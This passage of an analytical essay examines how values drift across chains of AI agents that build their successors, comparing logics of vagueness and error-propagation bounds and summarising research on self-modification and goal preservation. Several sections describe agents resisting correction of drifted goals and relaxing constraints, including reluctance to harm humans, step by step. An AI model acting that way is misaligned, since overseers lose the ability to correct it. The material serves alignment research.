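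This is a good defence of using a sharp tolerance, but it doesn't explain why the tolerance principle seemed true, and the engineer still faces a vague question about how much drift the founder would accept. The engineer faces the same question when choosing a distance for agents with several values. De Alfaro and colleagues take the largest difference over everything they measure, so a loss of 0.05 in honesty counts the same as a loss of 0.05 in kindness. Doubling the honesty scale would make honesty the deciding value and could change which generation fails first.

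## Whether the three accounts disagree, and whether a small step can ever matter

All three approaches give the bound nε because similarity degrees and weighted sharpenings are distances in another notation. They differ on the tolerance principle, the rule that a small step never matters.

### Turning similarity into distance

Suppose a similarity degree s is Łukasiewicz-transitive. Then for any three agents

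s(x, y) + s(y, z) − 1 ≤ s(x, z),

and subtracting both sides from 1 gives

1 − s(x, z) ≤ (1 − s(x, y)) + (1 − s(y, z)).

So 1 − s obeys the triangle inequality. Reversing the steps turns any distance that never exceeds 1 into a Łukasiewicz-transitive similarity. For a product-transitive similarity, the distance is −log s, because logarithms turn multiplication into addition.

Recasens, in *A Small Course on Indistinguishability Operators*, goes further, claiming that for any t-norm at least as large as Łukasiewicz's, s is transitive exactly when 1 − s is a distance. This fails for the product, because in the running example 1 − s is the value distance but s is not product-transitive. Only one direction holds, namely that if s is product-transitive, then 1 − s is a distance.

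The functions 1 − s and −log s are *additive generators*, which turn degrees into distances and the t-norm into addition. A continuous t-norm has a continuous generator exactly when it is *Archimedean*, meaning that if we keep combining a degree below 1 with itself, the result eventually drops below any positive number. The Łukasiewicz and product t-norms are Archimedean, but minimum is not, because combining 0.98 with itself always gives 0.98.

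Some plausible conversions from distance to similarity fail. In *Indistinguishability operators and generalized distances*, González-Hedström, Miñana and Valero (2025) prove that a function g must meet three conditions to turn every distance, including one-sided distances, into a similarity that is transitive for a t-norm T. It must equal 1 at distance 0, never increase as the distance grows, and satisfy T(g(a), g(b)) ≤ g(a + b).

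Scoring successors by squared difference, s = 1 − d², breaks the last condition for Łukasiewicz. Each step in the running example then has a similarity of 0.9996, so the Łukasiewicz bound would put a_20's similarity to the founder at 0.992 or higher, but it is actually 0.84. Squaring shrinks small differences proportionally more than large ones, so adding up the twenty squared steps understates the squared difference between a_20 and the founder.

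*On the structure of F-indistinguishability operators* (1985) proves more generally that every T-transitive similarity comes from a family of graded properties. Two agents are as similar as their lowest degree of agreement on any property in the family, which corresponds to defining distance as the largest difference on any property.

The running example needs only one property, the weight on the protected interest. From this property, Łukasiewicz logic generates the similarity 1 − d, and product logic generates the ratio of the smaller weight to the larger. That ratio is 0.975 for the founder and a_1, and 0.50 for the founder and a_20. The twenty step ratios multiply to exactly 0.50, so the product bound holds for this measure. But the ratio treats a fall from 0.80 to 0.40 as equal to a fall from 0.40 to 0.20, while 1 − d treats the first fall as larger. So a founder who picks a t-norm and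 lets it generate the similarity also decides which losses count as large.

### When the longest step bounds the whole chain

If s is minimum-transitive, then d = 1 − s is an *ultrametric*, a distance for which

d(x, z) ≤ max(d(x, y), d(y, z)).

Applied along a chain, this means that the founder and the last agent are no further apart than the longest single step.

The weights in the running example don't behave like this, and forcing them to do so gives strange results. Recasens describes the smallest minimum-transitive similarity that is nowhere below a given one. For the running example, it gives every pair of different agents, including the founder and a_20, a similarity of 0.98. Another of his constructions approximates from below, and it lowers the similarity of the founder and a_1 to 0.60.

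Some values might have this structure, though. Suppose each agent has a ranked list of principles, and the distance between two agents depends only on the highest-ranked principle on which they differ. This distance is an ultrametric. If each generation may revise only the tenth principle and those below it, the top nine are intact after a thousand generations. But the distance doesn't measure how many changes accumulate further down, so the lineage could replace every principle from the tenth on while the distance stayed small.

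Some bounds lie between the sum of the steps and the longest step. If d(x, z)^p ≤ d(x, y)^p + d(y, z)^p for some p of at least 1, the drift after n steps of size ε is at most ε times the pth root of n. For twenty steps of 0.02, the bound is 0.40 at p = 1, about 0.09 at p = 2 and about 0.027 at p = 10. Valverde and Ovchinnikov, in *Representation of Fuzzy Symmetric Relations*, show that every minimum-transitive similarity is a limit of similarities that are transitive for Archimedean t-norms. A founder can use the tighter bound from a larger p only if the distances between values satisfy the inequality for that p, and in the running example they satisfy it only at p = 1.

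### Sharpenings as a distance between verdicts

Weighted sharpenings also define a distance between two agents, which is the total weight of the sharpenings that accept one and reject the other. A sharpening that separates agent x from agent z must also separate any third agent y from one of them, so the distance satisfies the triangle inequality. One minus this distance is therefore a Łukasiewicz-transitive similarity, which is why the union bound and the Łukasiewicz bound have the same form.

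With equal weight on the five thresholds from 0.03 to 0.10, the founder and a_1 are at distance 0. Each of the next five steps has length 1/5, and every step after a_6 has length 0. The whole chain therefore has length 1, all of it accumulated by generation 6. This distance measures change in verdicts rather than in values.

The three approaches can therefore share their arithmetic and still tell the founder different things about the same chain.

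| | Fuzzy similarity (Łukasiewicz) | Sharpenings | Metric temporal logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | A similarity degree for each step | The admissible thresholds and each agent's verdict under them | A distance, a step limit, a tolerance and a number of generations |
| One step | Close to degree 0.98 | Close on every sharpening | Within a limit of 0.03, with 0.01 to spare |
| Generation 20 | Similar to the founder to degree 0.60 | Not close to the founder on any sharpening | Outside a tolerance of 0.10 by 0.30 |
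| Strongest bound from steps of at most 0.02 | Similarity of at least 1 − 0.02n | No departure before generation 2 on any sharpening | Distance of at most 0.02n, so within 0.10 for five generations |
| What it can't state | A yes-or-no verdict, unless someone picks a cut-off | How much worse a_20 is than a_6 | That people disagree about the tolerance |

The bound in the sharpenings column borrows its arithmetic from the distance.

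### Is the tolerance principle true?

With a fixed tolerance of 0.10, the tolerance principle is false, because a_5 is acceptable and a_6 is not. For supervaluationists, the principle is false on every sharpening, although no single application of it is false on all of them.

Fuzzy logicians are supposed to find the principle nearly true, but this depends on two choices, one of which is how fast acceptability falls. The figure of 0.95 comes from assuming an even fall over twenty generations. If the degree is instead the share of the five thresholds under which an agent is acceptable, acceptability falls from 1 at a_1 to 0 at a_6, and the principle is true only to degree 0.80.

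The other choice is how to read the conditional. Smith reads "if A then B" as "not A, or B". The conditional from a_10 to a_11 then has a degree of truth of 0.50, the larger of 0.50 for "not A" and 0.45 for "B", so the tolerance principle is only half true even with the slow fall. Smith rejects the principle and replaces it with *closeness*, which says that if two agents are similar in the relevant respects, the claims that they are acceptable have similar degrees of truth. Closeness is the step formula applied to degrees of truth, and it allows twenty small losses to add up to a large one.

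The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a 1981 proposal by Hans Kamp on which each instance of the principle is true in its own context, which includes what the speaker has already accepted. The general principle is still false, because adding it to the context makes the context incoherent. Holliday explains that intuitionists can deny that the chain lacks a sharp cut-off without having to say that it has one.

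### A boundary that nobody can know

Epistemicists hold that vagueness is ignorance of where a sharp boundary lies. Williamson, whose 1994 book is the best-known defence of this view, thinks that removing one particular grain turns a heap into a non-heap. On this view, "close enough" also has exactly one correct threshold, and the tolerance principle fails at one particular successor.

The obvious objection is that nothing seems to fix such a boundary. According to the encyclopedia, Williamson answers that the way speakers are disposed to use the word determines the boundary, but too intricately for anyone to work out. Even defenders of the view admit that it is hard to believe.

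Their explanation of the ignorance is more useful to a founder. A slight, unnoticed change in how people use a word would have moved its boundary slightly. *Can Vagueness Cut Out At Any Order?* explains that a claim is therefore knowable only if it is true under every interpretation that could easily have been the correct one. Suppose the correct threshold is 0.07 but could easily have been anything from 0.05 to 0.09. Agent a_3, at distance 0.06, is acceptable, but nobody can know this, because it would not have been acceptable if the threshold were 0.05. Agent a_2 is the last one that anyone can know to be acceptable.

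This has the form of supertruth, with "could easily have been correct" in place of "admissible". But the supervaluationist says that "a_3 is acceptable" is neither true nor false, while the epistemicist says it is one or the other.

The general rule is a *margin for error principle*: if someone knows that an agent is acceptable, then the next agent is acceptable too. The tolerance principle was φ → □φ, and the margin principle is Kφ → □φ, where K means "someone knows that". The K stops the sorites because the principle establishes only that the next agent is acceptable, and applying it again would require someone to *know* that it is.

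The sorites returns if anyone who knows something also knows that they know it, which is called the KK principle. Suppose a reviewer knows that a_1 is acceptable. By KK, they know that they know this. If they also know the margin principle, they can deduce, and so know, that a_2 is acceptable. After nineteen rounds of this reasoning, they would know that a_20 is acceptable. KK is axiom 4 for knowledge, so the epistemicist blocks the argument by rejecting the same axiom that failed for closeness. *Williamson on vagueness, the margin of error principle, and the KK principle* (2023) discusses Williamson's attempt to refute KK and raises difficulties for the approach.

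The width of the margin depends on which interpretations are sufficiently similar to the correct one, and Williamson accepts that "sufficiently similar" is vague. *Can Vagueness Cut Out At Any Order?* uses this to argue that one interpretation may be similar enough to another by the other's standard but not by its own. If usage could easily have shifted the threshold to 0.03, the last knowably acceptable agent is a_1 instead of a_2, and the founder cannot tell which of the two it is.

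Mahtani (2008), in *Williamson on inexact knowledge*, objects that margin principles don't govern all inexact knowledge. She says the argument for them fails when the relevant quantity has the same value in all the close cases. A founder who writes down a tolerance of 0.10 avoids some of these questions, and then needs a margin only for errors in measuring the weights.

### Valid steps that do not chain

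The remaining view keeps the tolerance principle and gives up the assumption that valid steps always combine into a valid argument. Cobreros, Egré and colleagues (2012), in *Tolerant, Classical, Strict*, start by letting someone draw a sharp line, wherever they like, between the agents that count as acceptable and those that don't. They then define two further standards:

- An agent is *strictly* acceptable when every agent similar to it is on the acceptable side of the line.
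- An agent is *tolerantly* acceptable when at least one agent similar to it is on the acceptable side.

Strict and tolerant truth are the box and the diamond of modal logic, applied to "acceptable". A negation is tolerantly true when the sentence it negates is not strictly true, and strictly true when that sentence is not tolerantly true.

Suppose the line falls after a_5, and two agents are similar if their weights differ by at most 0.03, so only neighbours are similar. Going from a_4 to a_7 takes three steps.

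| Agent | Weight | On the acceptable side? | Strictly acceptable? | Tolerantly acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a_4 | 0.72 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| a_5 | 0.70 | Yes | No | Yes |
| a_6 | 0.68 | No | No | Yes |
| a_7 | 0.66 | No | No | No |

Cobreros and colleagues prefer to call an argument valid if its conclusion is tolerantly true whenever its premises are strictly true. On this definition, the tolerance principle and modus ponens (the rule that takes us from A and "if A then B" to B) are both valid. If a_4 is strictly acceptable, its neighbour a_5 is on the acceptable side, so a_5 is tolerantly acceptable. We can also infer that a_6 is tolerantly acceptable, because it is similar to a_5. But a_7 isn't similar to any agent on the acceptable side, so the inference from a_4 to a_7 is invalid.

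The steps don't chain because each inference requires a strictly true premise but guarantees only a tolerantly true conclusion, which isn't enough for the next inference.

This logic limits how far a valid argument can reach, but it doesn't limit how far the lineage can drift, since nothing in it stops a_7 from building a_8. From the fact that the founder is strictly acceptable, a reviewer can conclude at most that an agent two links of similarity away is tolerantly acceptable. If the threshold for similarity is 0.03, that agent is at most 0.06 from the founder. The argument's reach depends only on this threshold, not on the size of the steps between generations. If each step is at most 0.001, the argument covers sixty generations, while the distance bound guarantees that a hundred generations stay within 0.10.

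The view has two drawbacks. In the table, "a_6 is acceptable and a_5 is not" is tolerantly true, because a_6 is tolerantly acceptable and a_5 is not strictly acceptable. But a_6 gives the protected interest *less* weight than a_5. Supervaluationism was designed to rule out sentences like this. Cobreros and colleagues also treat similarity as perfectly precise, so they leave out the dispute over the threshold.

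Cobreros, Egre and colleagues (2010), in *Tolerance and mixed consequence in a super/sub-valuationist setting*, extend mixed standards to sharpenings. One way is to require the premises to be true on every sharpening and the conclusion to be true on at least one. With the five thresholds, a reviewer can then infer "a_2 is acceptable" from "a_1 is acceptable", but can't use that conclusion as a premise to infer that a_3 is acceptable, because a_2 isn't acceptable on every threshold.

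The difference from fuzzy logic may also be smaller than it looks. Smith counts an argument as valid if, whenever every premise is more than 0.5 true, the conclusion is at least 0.5 true. Cobreros, Égré and colleagues (2024) point out in *Tolerance and Degrees of Truth* that this definition has the same form as theirs, and they show that both systems fit into a framework with only three truth values.

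Smith argued that three values are too few, since no middle value could be very close to both truth and falsity, so some neighbours would still differ by a "jolt". They reply that this depends on what the middle value means. If it means "both", then a_4 and a_5 share the status "acceptable", and a_6 and a_7 share "not acceptable", so no two neighbours have wholly different statuses. This is a fair reply about truth values, but it is less helpful to a reviewer, who must either approve or refuse a_6.

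### Approving the next successor

The reviewer who approves any agent close enough to the last approved one ends up approving a_20. On every view described here, a_20 is unacceptable, so approving it was a mistake. The views differ on whether some earlier approval was the one that went wrong.

| View | Did one step go from acceptable to unacceptable? | Where to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Łukasiewicz fuzzy logic | No step is wholly wrong, but each can cost a little | At a degree the founder chooses |
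| Supervaluationism | Yes, but no particular step | After a_1 to be safe, after a_5 at the latest |
| Fixed tolerance of 0.10 | Yes, the step to a_6 | After a_5 |
| Epistemicism | Yes, and nobody can know which | At the last agent known to be acceptable |
| Strict-tolerant logic | Tolerantly true, never strictly true | The argument for approval runs out after two links |

Fuzzy logic and strict-tolerant logic permit every step. An intuitionist would deny that all the steps were fine without concluding that at least one was not.

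The fuzzy logician's advice depends heavily on how the degrees are assigned. If acceptability falls evenly over twenty generations and the founder requires a degree of at least 0.5, the reviewer stops the lineage after a_10, which is 0.20 from the founder and beyond even the most lenient threshold. If each agent's degree is instead the share of the five thresholds it meets, the reviewer applying the same rule stops the lineage after a_3.

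Epistemicism gives a reviewer the most cautious rule, which is to approve an agent only if they know it is acceptable. The margin principle implies that the agent after any approved one is also acceptable, so the reviewer always stops at least one generation before the boundary. In practice this is close to the supervaluationist's safe option, although the two accounts disagree about whether a boundary exists.

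None of this changes how an individual decision feels. Dorothy Edgington, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a dieter who doesn't care about the difference one chocolate will make, and someone with an unwelcome task for whom doing it tomorrow is always as good as doing it today. Both can be right about every choice and still end up with a result they didn't want. If each successor is also slightly more capable than the last, the reviewer has a reason to approve it and only a seemingly negligible reason to refuse.

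Waiting until a successor seems unacceptable is risky for another reason. Diana Raffman has suggested that when a speaker going through such a series switches from yes to no, cases they accepted moments ago also start to seem like noes. A reviewer who first refuses at a_9 might then judge that a_7 and a_8 were unacceptable too. A speaker judging colour samples can simply reclassify them, but the reviewer's new judgment comes too late to stop a_7 from building a_8.

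## Whether small errors per generation stay small

It helps a reviewer to know how soon the lineage will reach the point where the chain should stop. If each generation drifts by at most ε, then n generations drift by at most nε, but this bound doesn't describe how one generation's error affects the next. A scribe copying a manuscript that contains a mistake might repeat the mistake, correct it, or misread the next sentence because of it. All three families of logic take the steps between agents as given, so they don't determine whether a successor repeats the errors it inherits, corrects them, or makes new ones because of them.

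### Inherited errors can shrink, persist or grow

Let D_k be the distance between the founder and a_k. A simple model of inheritance is

D_{k+1} ≤ L·D_k + ε,

where ε is now the most *new* error that one generation can add, and L is the factor by which it multiplies the drift it inherits. The founder has no drift, so D_0 = 0. Applying the rule repeatedly gives D_1 ≤ ε, then D_2 ≤ Lε + ε, and in general

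D_n ≤ ε(1 + L + L² + ... + L^(n−1)).

If L is 1, this is nε again. If L is below 1, the sum never exceeds ε/(1 − L), and if L is above 1, it grows exponentially. With ε = 0.02, the bounds are:

| Generation | L = 0.8 | L = 1 | L = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.020 | 0.02 | 0.020 |
| 2 | 0.036 | 0.04 | 0.042 |
| 5 | 0.067 | 0.10 | 0.122 |
| 10 | 0.089 | 0.20 | 0.319 |
| 20 | 0.099 | 0.40 | 1.146 |

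At L = 0.8, the drift stays below 0.10 forever. A generation that inherited a drift of 0.10 would remove a fifth of it, or 0.02, which is also the most it could add. At L = 1.1, the guarantee of staying within 0.10 lasts four generations instead of five. The bound becomes useless at generation 17, when it passes 0.80, because no weight between 0 and 1 is more than 0.80 away from the founder's. By generation 20, the bound is about 1.15.

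A founder can write the assumption in temporal logic as G(|Xw − c| ≤ L|w − c| + ε), but the value of L has to come from knowledge of how these agents build their successors. If a reviewer also refuses every step larger than ε = 0.02, then by the triangle inequality the drift after n generations is at most nε, whatever L is. If drift grew as fast as L = 1.1 allows, the steps would keep getting larger, and the step from a_5 to a_6 would be 0.032, which is over the reviewer's limit.

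A value of L below 1 guarantees some limit on drift, but the limit may be far too high. Suppose each agent trains its successor in a way that moves the weight 4% closer to 0.30. The first successor loses 4% of the initial 0.50 gap, which is 0.02, and every later step is smaller. This lineage obeys the recurrence with L = 0.96 and ε = 0.02, so its drift can never exceed 0.02/0.04, or 0.50, but it approaches that limit as the weight approaches 0.30. With ε = 0.02, L must be at most 0.8 to guarantee that drift stays within the most lenient threshold, 0.10, and at most one third for the strictest, 0.03.

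Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*, calculates that a hypothetical alignment technique with 99.9% accuracy would fall to about 95% after 50 generations and to just over 60% after 500. The inaccuracy follows the same recurrence, with L = 0.999 and ε = 0.001, so its limit is 1, which is complete failure. This calculation assumes that every generation is equally accurate and that none repairs an earlier failure. Clark also warns that today's techniques may break once AI systems are much smarter than their supervisors, in which case accuracy would fall faster.

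Nobody can estimate L for real systems because there is no long chain of autonomous successors to observe. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80 percent of its merged code*, alignment is the part of this future Anthropic is least sure about. The company warns that misalignment could compound, but it also allows for a better outcome if the model is sufficiently capable and well aligned.

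One experiment by Anthropic bears indirectly on whether a predecessor could correct a more capable successor. Anthropic asked a team of Claude agents to find ways for a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. Scores ran from 0%, the weak supervisor's own performance, to 100%, the performance of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week, and the agents reached 97% after a combined 800 hours. However, the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. The experiment also used a task with correct answers, and questions about a successor's values may not have them.

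### Random errors partly cancel

The recurrence gives the worst case, in which every error points the same way. If each generation instead moves the weight up or down by 0.02 with equal probability, independently of earlier generations, the average drift is zero. Variances of independent errors add, so the standard deviation of the drift after n generations is 0.02√n. After 20 generations this is about 0.09, compared with a worst-case drift of 0.40. The standard deviation reaches 0.40 after 400 generations.

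This describes typical lineages, but many drift further. About 26% of lineages are more than 0.10 from the founder at generation 20, and about 38% have been that far away at some point by then. The drift also depends on how agents inherit errors. If L is 0.8, the standard deviation levels off at about 0.03, and if L is 1.1, it reaches about 0.29 at generation 20.

Errors are unlikely to be independent if every generation uses the same method to build its successor. A flaw in the training data or in the test for honesty would cause the same error repeatedly. If the errors of any two generations have a correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation of the total error after 20 generations is about 0.29, compared with 0.09 for independent errors.

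The assumption that the errors average zero is just as doubtful. Suppose they have a slight downward bias of 0.002 per generation. Its accumulated effect is hard to notice at first, but it grows in proportion to the number of generations, n, while the random part grows only as √n. By generation 100, each contributes 0.20.

Choosing between candidates can create such a bias even when the errors have none. Suppose each agent builds two candidates, each with a random error of 0.02 up or down in the weight it gives the protected interest, and keeps the one that performs better. If a lower weight improves performance, the weight falls unless both errors are upward, so it falls three times out of four. The average loss is 0.01 per generation, or 0.20 after twenty generations.

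### Reasons for an agent to guard its goals

The size of L would matter much less if agents could keep ε close to zero, and they have a motive to try. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to preserve their goals unless something explicitly counteracts that tendency.

Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a conference talk on the paper, gives the reasoning. An agent that makes its algorithms more efficient will perform better from then on. But if the change also subtly alters its goals, all its later behavior might be bad by its current standards. The agent will therefore study itself carefully before changing anything. It will also foresee that later versions will want to modify themselves, so it has a reason to state its present goals clearly for them.

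Omohundro allows three exceptions. An agent might have a utility function that refers to itself, such as one that rewards having a stored utility function of zero. It might add a desire for retaliation to deter an opponent. Or it might save storage space by deleting parts of its utility function that it doesn't expect to use. He considers the last case unlikely, but it could matter in a successor chain, because a later generation may need a part that an earlier one deleted as useless.

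Errors of reasoning might even shrink over the generations. According to *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), any irrationality in a system is an opportunity for self-improvement, so systems will work to become more rational.

But a more rational agent is better at pursuing the goals it has now. If a_5 has a weight of 0.70, the drive to preserve goals gives it a reason to pass on 0.70 rather than restore the founder's 0.80, and to resist anyone who tries to correct the drift. The argument therefore supports a small ε but not an L below 1.

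An agent that can't check its successor's goals might also decide not to build a successor. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that the incentives to self-improve are more complicated than the classic arguments for AI risk assume. Such caution would prevent drift by ending the lineage, so long chains would come from agents that were confident, careless or indifferent to the risk.

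### When perfect rationality prevents drift

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) turned the argument for goal preservation into a theorem. At each step in its model, an agent chooses both an action in the world and the *policy*, or rule for choosing actions, that it will follow at the next step. The environment then responds with an observation. The agent receives a utility between 0 and 1 at every step, and multiplies utility k steps ahead by γ^k, where the discount factor γ is below 1.

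They compare three ways for an agent to evaluate its future:

- A *hedonistic* agent judges the future by whatever utility function it will have then. Its best plan is to adopt a utility function that gives everything the maximum score.
- An *ignorant* agent uses its current utility function, but predicts its future actions as if its policy could not change. It is indifferent between modifying itself and leaving itself alone, so it may damage itself by accident.
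- A *realistic* agent uses its current utility function and correctly predicts what a modified version of itself would do.

In one of their examples, an agent that plays chess through a text interface discovers a bug that lets it rewrite its utility function. A hedonistic agent would give itself a permanent maximum score. A realistic agent would leave its utility function alone because it would foresee that its modified self would no longer care about winning.

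If a realistic agent's first policy is optimal, the theorem guarantees that every later policy does exactly as well by the original utility function as the first would have done in the same situation. The proof is by induction. Suppose the current policy is optimal, but a possible next policy would act suboptimally after some observation. Every observation has a positive probability in this model, so adopting that policy would lower expected utility, and an optimal agent would not adopt it. The next policy is therefore also optimal, and the same argument applies to each later one.

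In the recurrence, this agent has ε = 0, so its drift stays at zero for any L. The theorem therefore does not show what would happen to a nonzero error.

The result covers only situations that arise, so a later policy might act badly in situations that never occur. Everitt and colleagues point out that stability is unwelcome if the designers chose the wrong utility function, since the agent will resist correction. An agent that is supposed to learn its values over time may modify itself so that it stops learning. The theorem also assumes that the agent optimises perfectly and knows what each modification will do.

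### What a small imperfection can cost

*Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) keeps the model but drops the assumption that the agent is perfectly rational. The agent can still modify itself freely, and no human can correct it. The paper considers how much utility the lineage could lose from time t onwards, compared with putting the original agent back in charge at time t. This loss is not discounted back to the beginning. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the most that any agent can gain or lose is 1/(1 − γ), or 10.

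They study four kinds of imperfection and derive a worst-case loss for each.

| Agent | What is wrong with it | Largest loss | With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε-optimiser | Its choice may be up to ε worse than the best one | min(ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1 − γ)) | Rises from 0.01 to 10 |
| ε-misaligned | Its utility function is off by up to ε | 2ε/(1 − γ) | 0.2 |
| ε-ignorant | Its probabilities are off by up to ε | 2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)) | 1.65 |
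| ε-impatient | It discounts the future too heavily | Depends only on the two discount factors | About 8.5 out of 20, if the right factor is 0.95 |

The losses from impatience, misalignment and ignorance do not grow with time, though the loss from impatience can be very large. Only the ε-optimiser's loss grows. If an agent has all four imperfections, its worst-case loss is at most the sum of the losses from each.

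The proof of Theorem 7, the paper's bound for the ε-optimiser, is short. Suppose the expected loss from time t onwards is δ. Discounted to time 1, this loss is γ^(t−1)δ. The first agent is an ε-optimiser, so its choice loses at most ε, counting everything that follows from its choice of successor. Therefore γ^(t−1)δ ≤ ε, so δ ≤ ε/γ^(t−1). The loss also cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ), the maximum total utility.

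With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the bound is about 0.08 at t = 21 and about 1 at t = 45. It reaches its maximum of 10 at t = 67. A more patient agent is safe for longer. With γ = 0.99, the bound doesn't reach its maximum of 100 until t = 918.

Tětek and colleagues construct a lineage that comes within a factor of γ of the bound. One action is worth 1 and the other 0, and each policy hands over to the next. With the numbers above, the policies choose the good action for the first 66 steps and the bad one at every later step. The first agent's discounted loss is 10 × 0.9^66, or about 0.0096, so it counts as an ε-optimiser even though the lineage earns nothing from step 67 on.

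The bound limits only the average loss, as another of their examples shows, although the printed version seems to swap its two observations. With the same numbers, an agent could choose a successor that fails completely after an observation that has a one-in-a-thousand chance of occurring. The expected loss is then 0.009, within the permitted 0.01, but one lineage in a thousand loses nearly everything from the second step onward.

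By contrast, Theorem 9 gives a bound on the loss from a fixed error in the utility function that is the same at every time. If the agent's utility function is off by at most ε at each step, it misjudges the total value of any policy by at most ε/(1 − γ). Its loss is at most twice that, 2ε/(1 − γ), for the same reason that a founder loses at most 2d from a successor's choice. A perfect optimiser has no incentive to change its utility function, so it neither increases nor corrects the error.

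Making the errors random doesn't remove this loss. Suppose the good action is worth 1 and the bad one 1 − 2ε, and the agent misjudges each value by ε, up or down at random. A quarter of the time it underrates the good action and overrates the bad one, so the two look equally good. If it picks the bad one whenever they tie, over time it loses ε/(2(1 − γ)) on average, or 0.05 with the numbers above. Unlike errors in a weight, these losses can't cancel out, because no choice is better than the best one.

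### What Theorem 7 assumes

Theorem 7 assumes a bound on the total loss that results from the first agent's choice, discounted to the start. It places no limit on the distance between neighbouring agents, although Tětek and colleagues encourage readers to take it as a warning about chains in which each successor is close enough to the last when they suggest that value drift can happen "even if the error is bounded at every step".

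If every later agent also had to be an ε-optimiser by the founder's utility function when its turn came, the loss from any time onwards would be at most ε. In the example with 66 good steps, the agent in charge at step 67 is far from being an ε-optimiser, because it gives up all 10 units of utility.

That example doesn't involve gradual drift either. At step 57 the lineage has made no mistake yet, but the loss from then on is already about 3.5, because the disaster is only ten steps away. The loss grows exponentially because a single sudden failure, which the founder had discounted almost to nothing, is getting closer. Without discounting, over a fixed number of steps, the same proof bounds the loss by ε at any time.

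The theorem is still relevant to successor chains. Tětek and colleagues note that a founder who truly cares less about the distant future has lost only ε by its own standards. But if the designers want good long-run results and added the discount only to make planning easier, a tiny error in the founder's choice can permit a disaster in the distant future.

Suppose instead that copying errors the predecessor can't prevent make each agent's utility function differ from its predecessor's by at most ε. By the triangle inequality, a_n's utility function differs from the founder's by at most nε. If a_n optimises perfectly and then stays in charge, Theorem 9 limits the founder's loss to 2nε/(1 − γ). With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, this is 0.2 per generation, so the bound reaches its maximum of 10 at generation 50. The bound grows linearly until then, as distance did when L was 1.

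Tětek and colleagues suspect that agents in many realistic models would also diverge exponentially unless someone corrected them, but say this needs further verification. They leave fully random errors for future work, along with agents that can reason explicitly about their own imperfections. Such an agent might be more reluctant to modify itself, although its reasoning about its imperfections could also contain errors.

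### When each version relaxes its own standard

*Schelling Shifts During AI Self-Modification*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes a kind of drift that proceeds by small steps. The name comes from "Schelling points", natural places to stop. An agent believes it would perform better if it relaxed some constraint. It is certain that a version of itself with 95% of its current adherence to the constraint would still behave perfectly, so it sets the limit at 95%.

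The next version makes the same judgement relative to its own level of adherence. It accepts 95% of 95%, or 90.25% of the original, which is less than the first agent was comfortable with. If every version does the same, adherence falls below half after 14 steps and to about 36% after 20. The loss of adherence follows the recurrence with L = 0.95 and ε = 0.05, so although each step is smaller in absolute terms than the last, the loss tends to 1 and the constraint disappears.

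These errors go in one direction, because every relaxation improves performance. They may also encourage further errors. In the essay's example, an agent reduces its reluctance to hurt humans by 5% to make decisions faster. Its successor is less reluctant, so it is more willing to reduce its reluctance again. Assuming a constant 5% cut therefore understates the drift. If the acceptable cut rose by one percentage point each time, from 5% to 6% to 7% and so on, adherence would fall below half its original level after eight steps.

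A commenter on the essay replies that AIs already have the right incentives here, since almost any AI will want to avoid value drift. The exception is an AI that starts well below human intelligence and improves itself, which the commenter thinks we should avoid building. Even that AI, in the commenter's view, should have an incentive to modify only its model of the world and never its values.

The reply is strongest for an agent that foresees the whole chain. A realistic agent in the sense of Everitt and colleagues would count the later reductions against the first one and refuse to make it. But the essay defines a Schelling shift as a failure to foresee those later reductions, so the right motive isn't enough. The agent must also predict how a smarter version of itself, perhaps ten versions later, will think about a constraint which that version cares about slightly less.

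A second commenter doubts that we should expect values to stay fixed. An agent may change one value to make it consistent with the others, and the original value may have been the mistake. If so, the lineage's values could settle away from the founder's, as in the chain that approached 0.30, and some people would call the result an improvement even though it is a loss under the founder's utility function.

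The essay's author accepts that an aligned AI would want to prevent drift, but thinks that one at or slightly above human level could still wrongly judge a small adjustment safe. People find it hard to predict how slightly changing one of their values would affect their later thinking about that value. The author also expects that, in a race, some organisations would let an AI adjust its values to perform better because they feared a rival would do the same.

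## Whether to compare a successor with its predecessor or with the founder

The constraint faded away because each version relaxed it by 5% relative to the version before. A reviewer could instead compare every version with the first. For a long chain, the choice of baseline affects the bound on drift far more than the choice among fuzzy degrees, sharpenings and distances.

### What each comparison guarantees

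A *predecessor comparison* accepts a new agent if it is at most ε from the agent just before it. A *founder comparison* accepts a new agent if it is at most δ from the founder.

The founder comparison bounds drift directly. Every agent that passes is within δ of the founder, whether it is the fifth or the five-thousandth. The triangle inequality then limits the distance between any two agents that pass:

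d(a_i, a_j) ≤ d(a_i, a_0) + d(a_0, a_j) ≤ 2δ.

With δ = 0.10, an agent and its successor could both pass the comparison with the founder while being 0.20 apart. A reviewer who objects to sudden jumps as well as drift can also compare each successor with its predecessor.

Suppose the measured distance between two agents can be off by up to η. An agent that passes the founder comparison may then be up to δ + η from the founder. An agent that passes the predecessor comparison may be up to ε + η from its predecessor, so after n generations the drift from the founder may be as large as n(ε + η). The table uses δ = 0.10, ε = 0.02 and η = 0.03.

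| Generation | Predecessor bound, no error | Predecessor bound, with error | Founder bound, with error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| 20 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.13 |

The predecessor comparison gives the better guarantee for two generations. By generation 16 its bound is 0.80, too loose to rule out any weight. Stricter limits don't stop drift from accumulating. Even a reviewer who accepted only successors with a measured distance of zero could let through drift of 0.03 per generation, or 0.60 over twenty.

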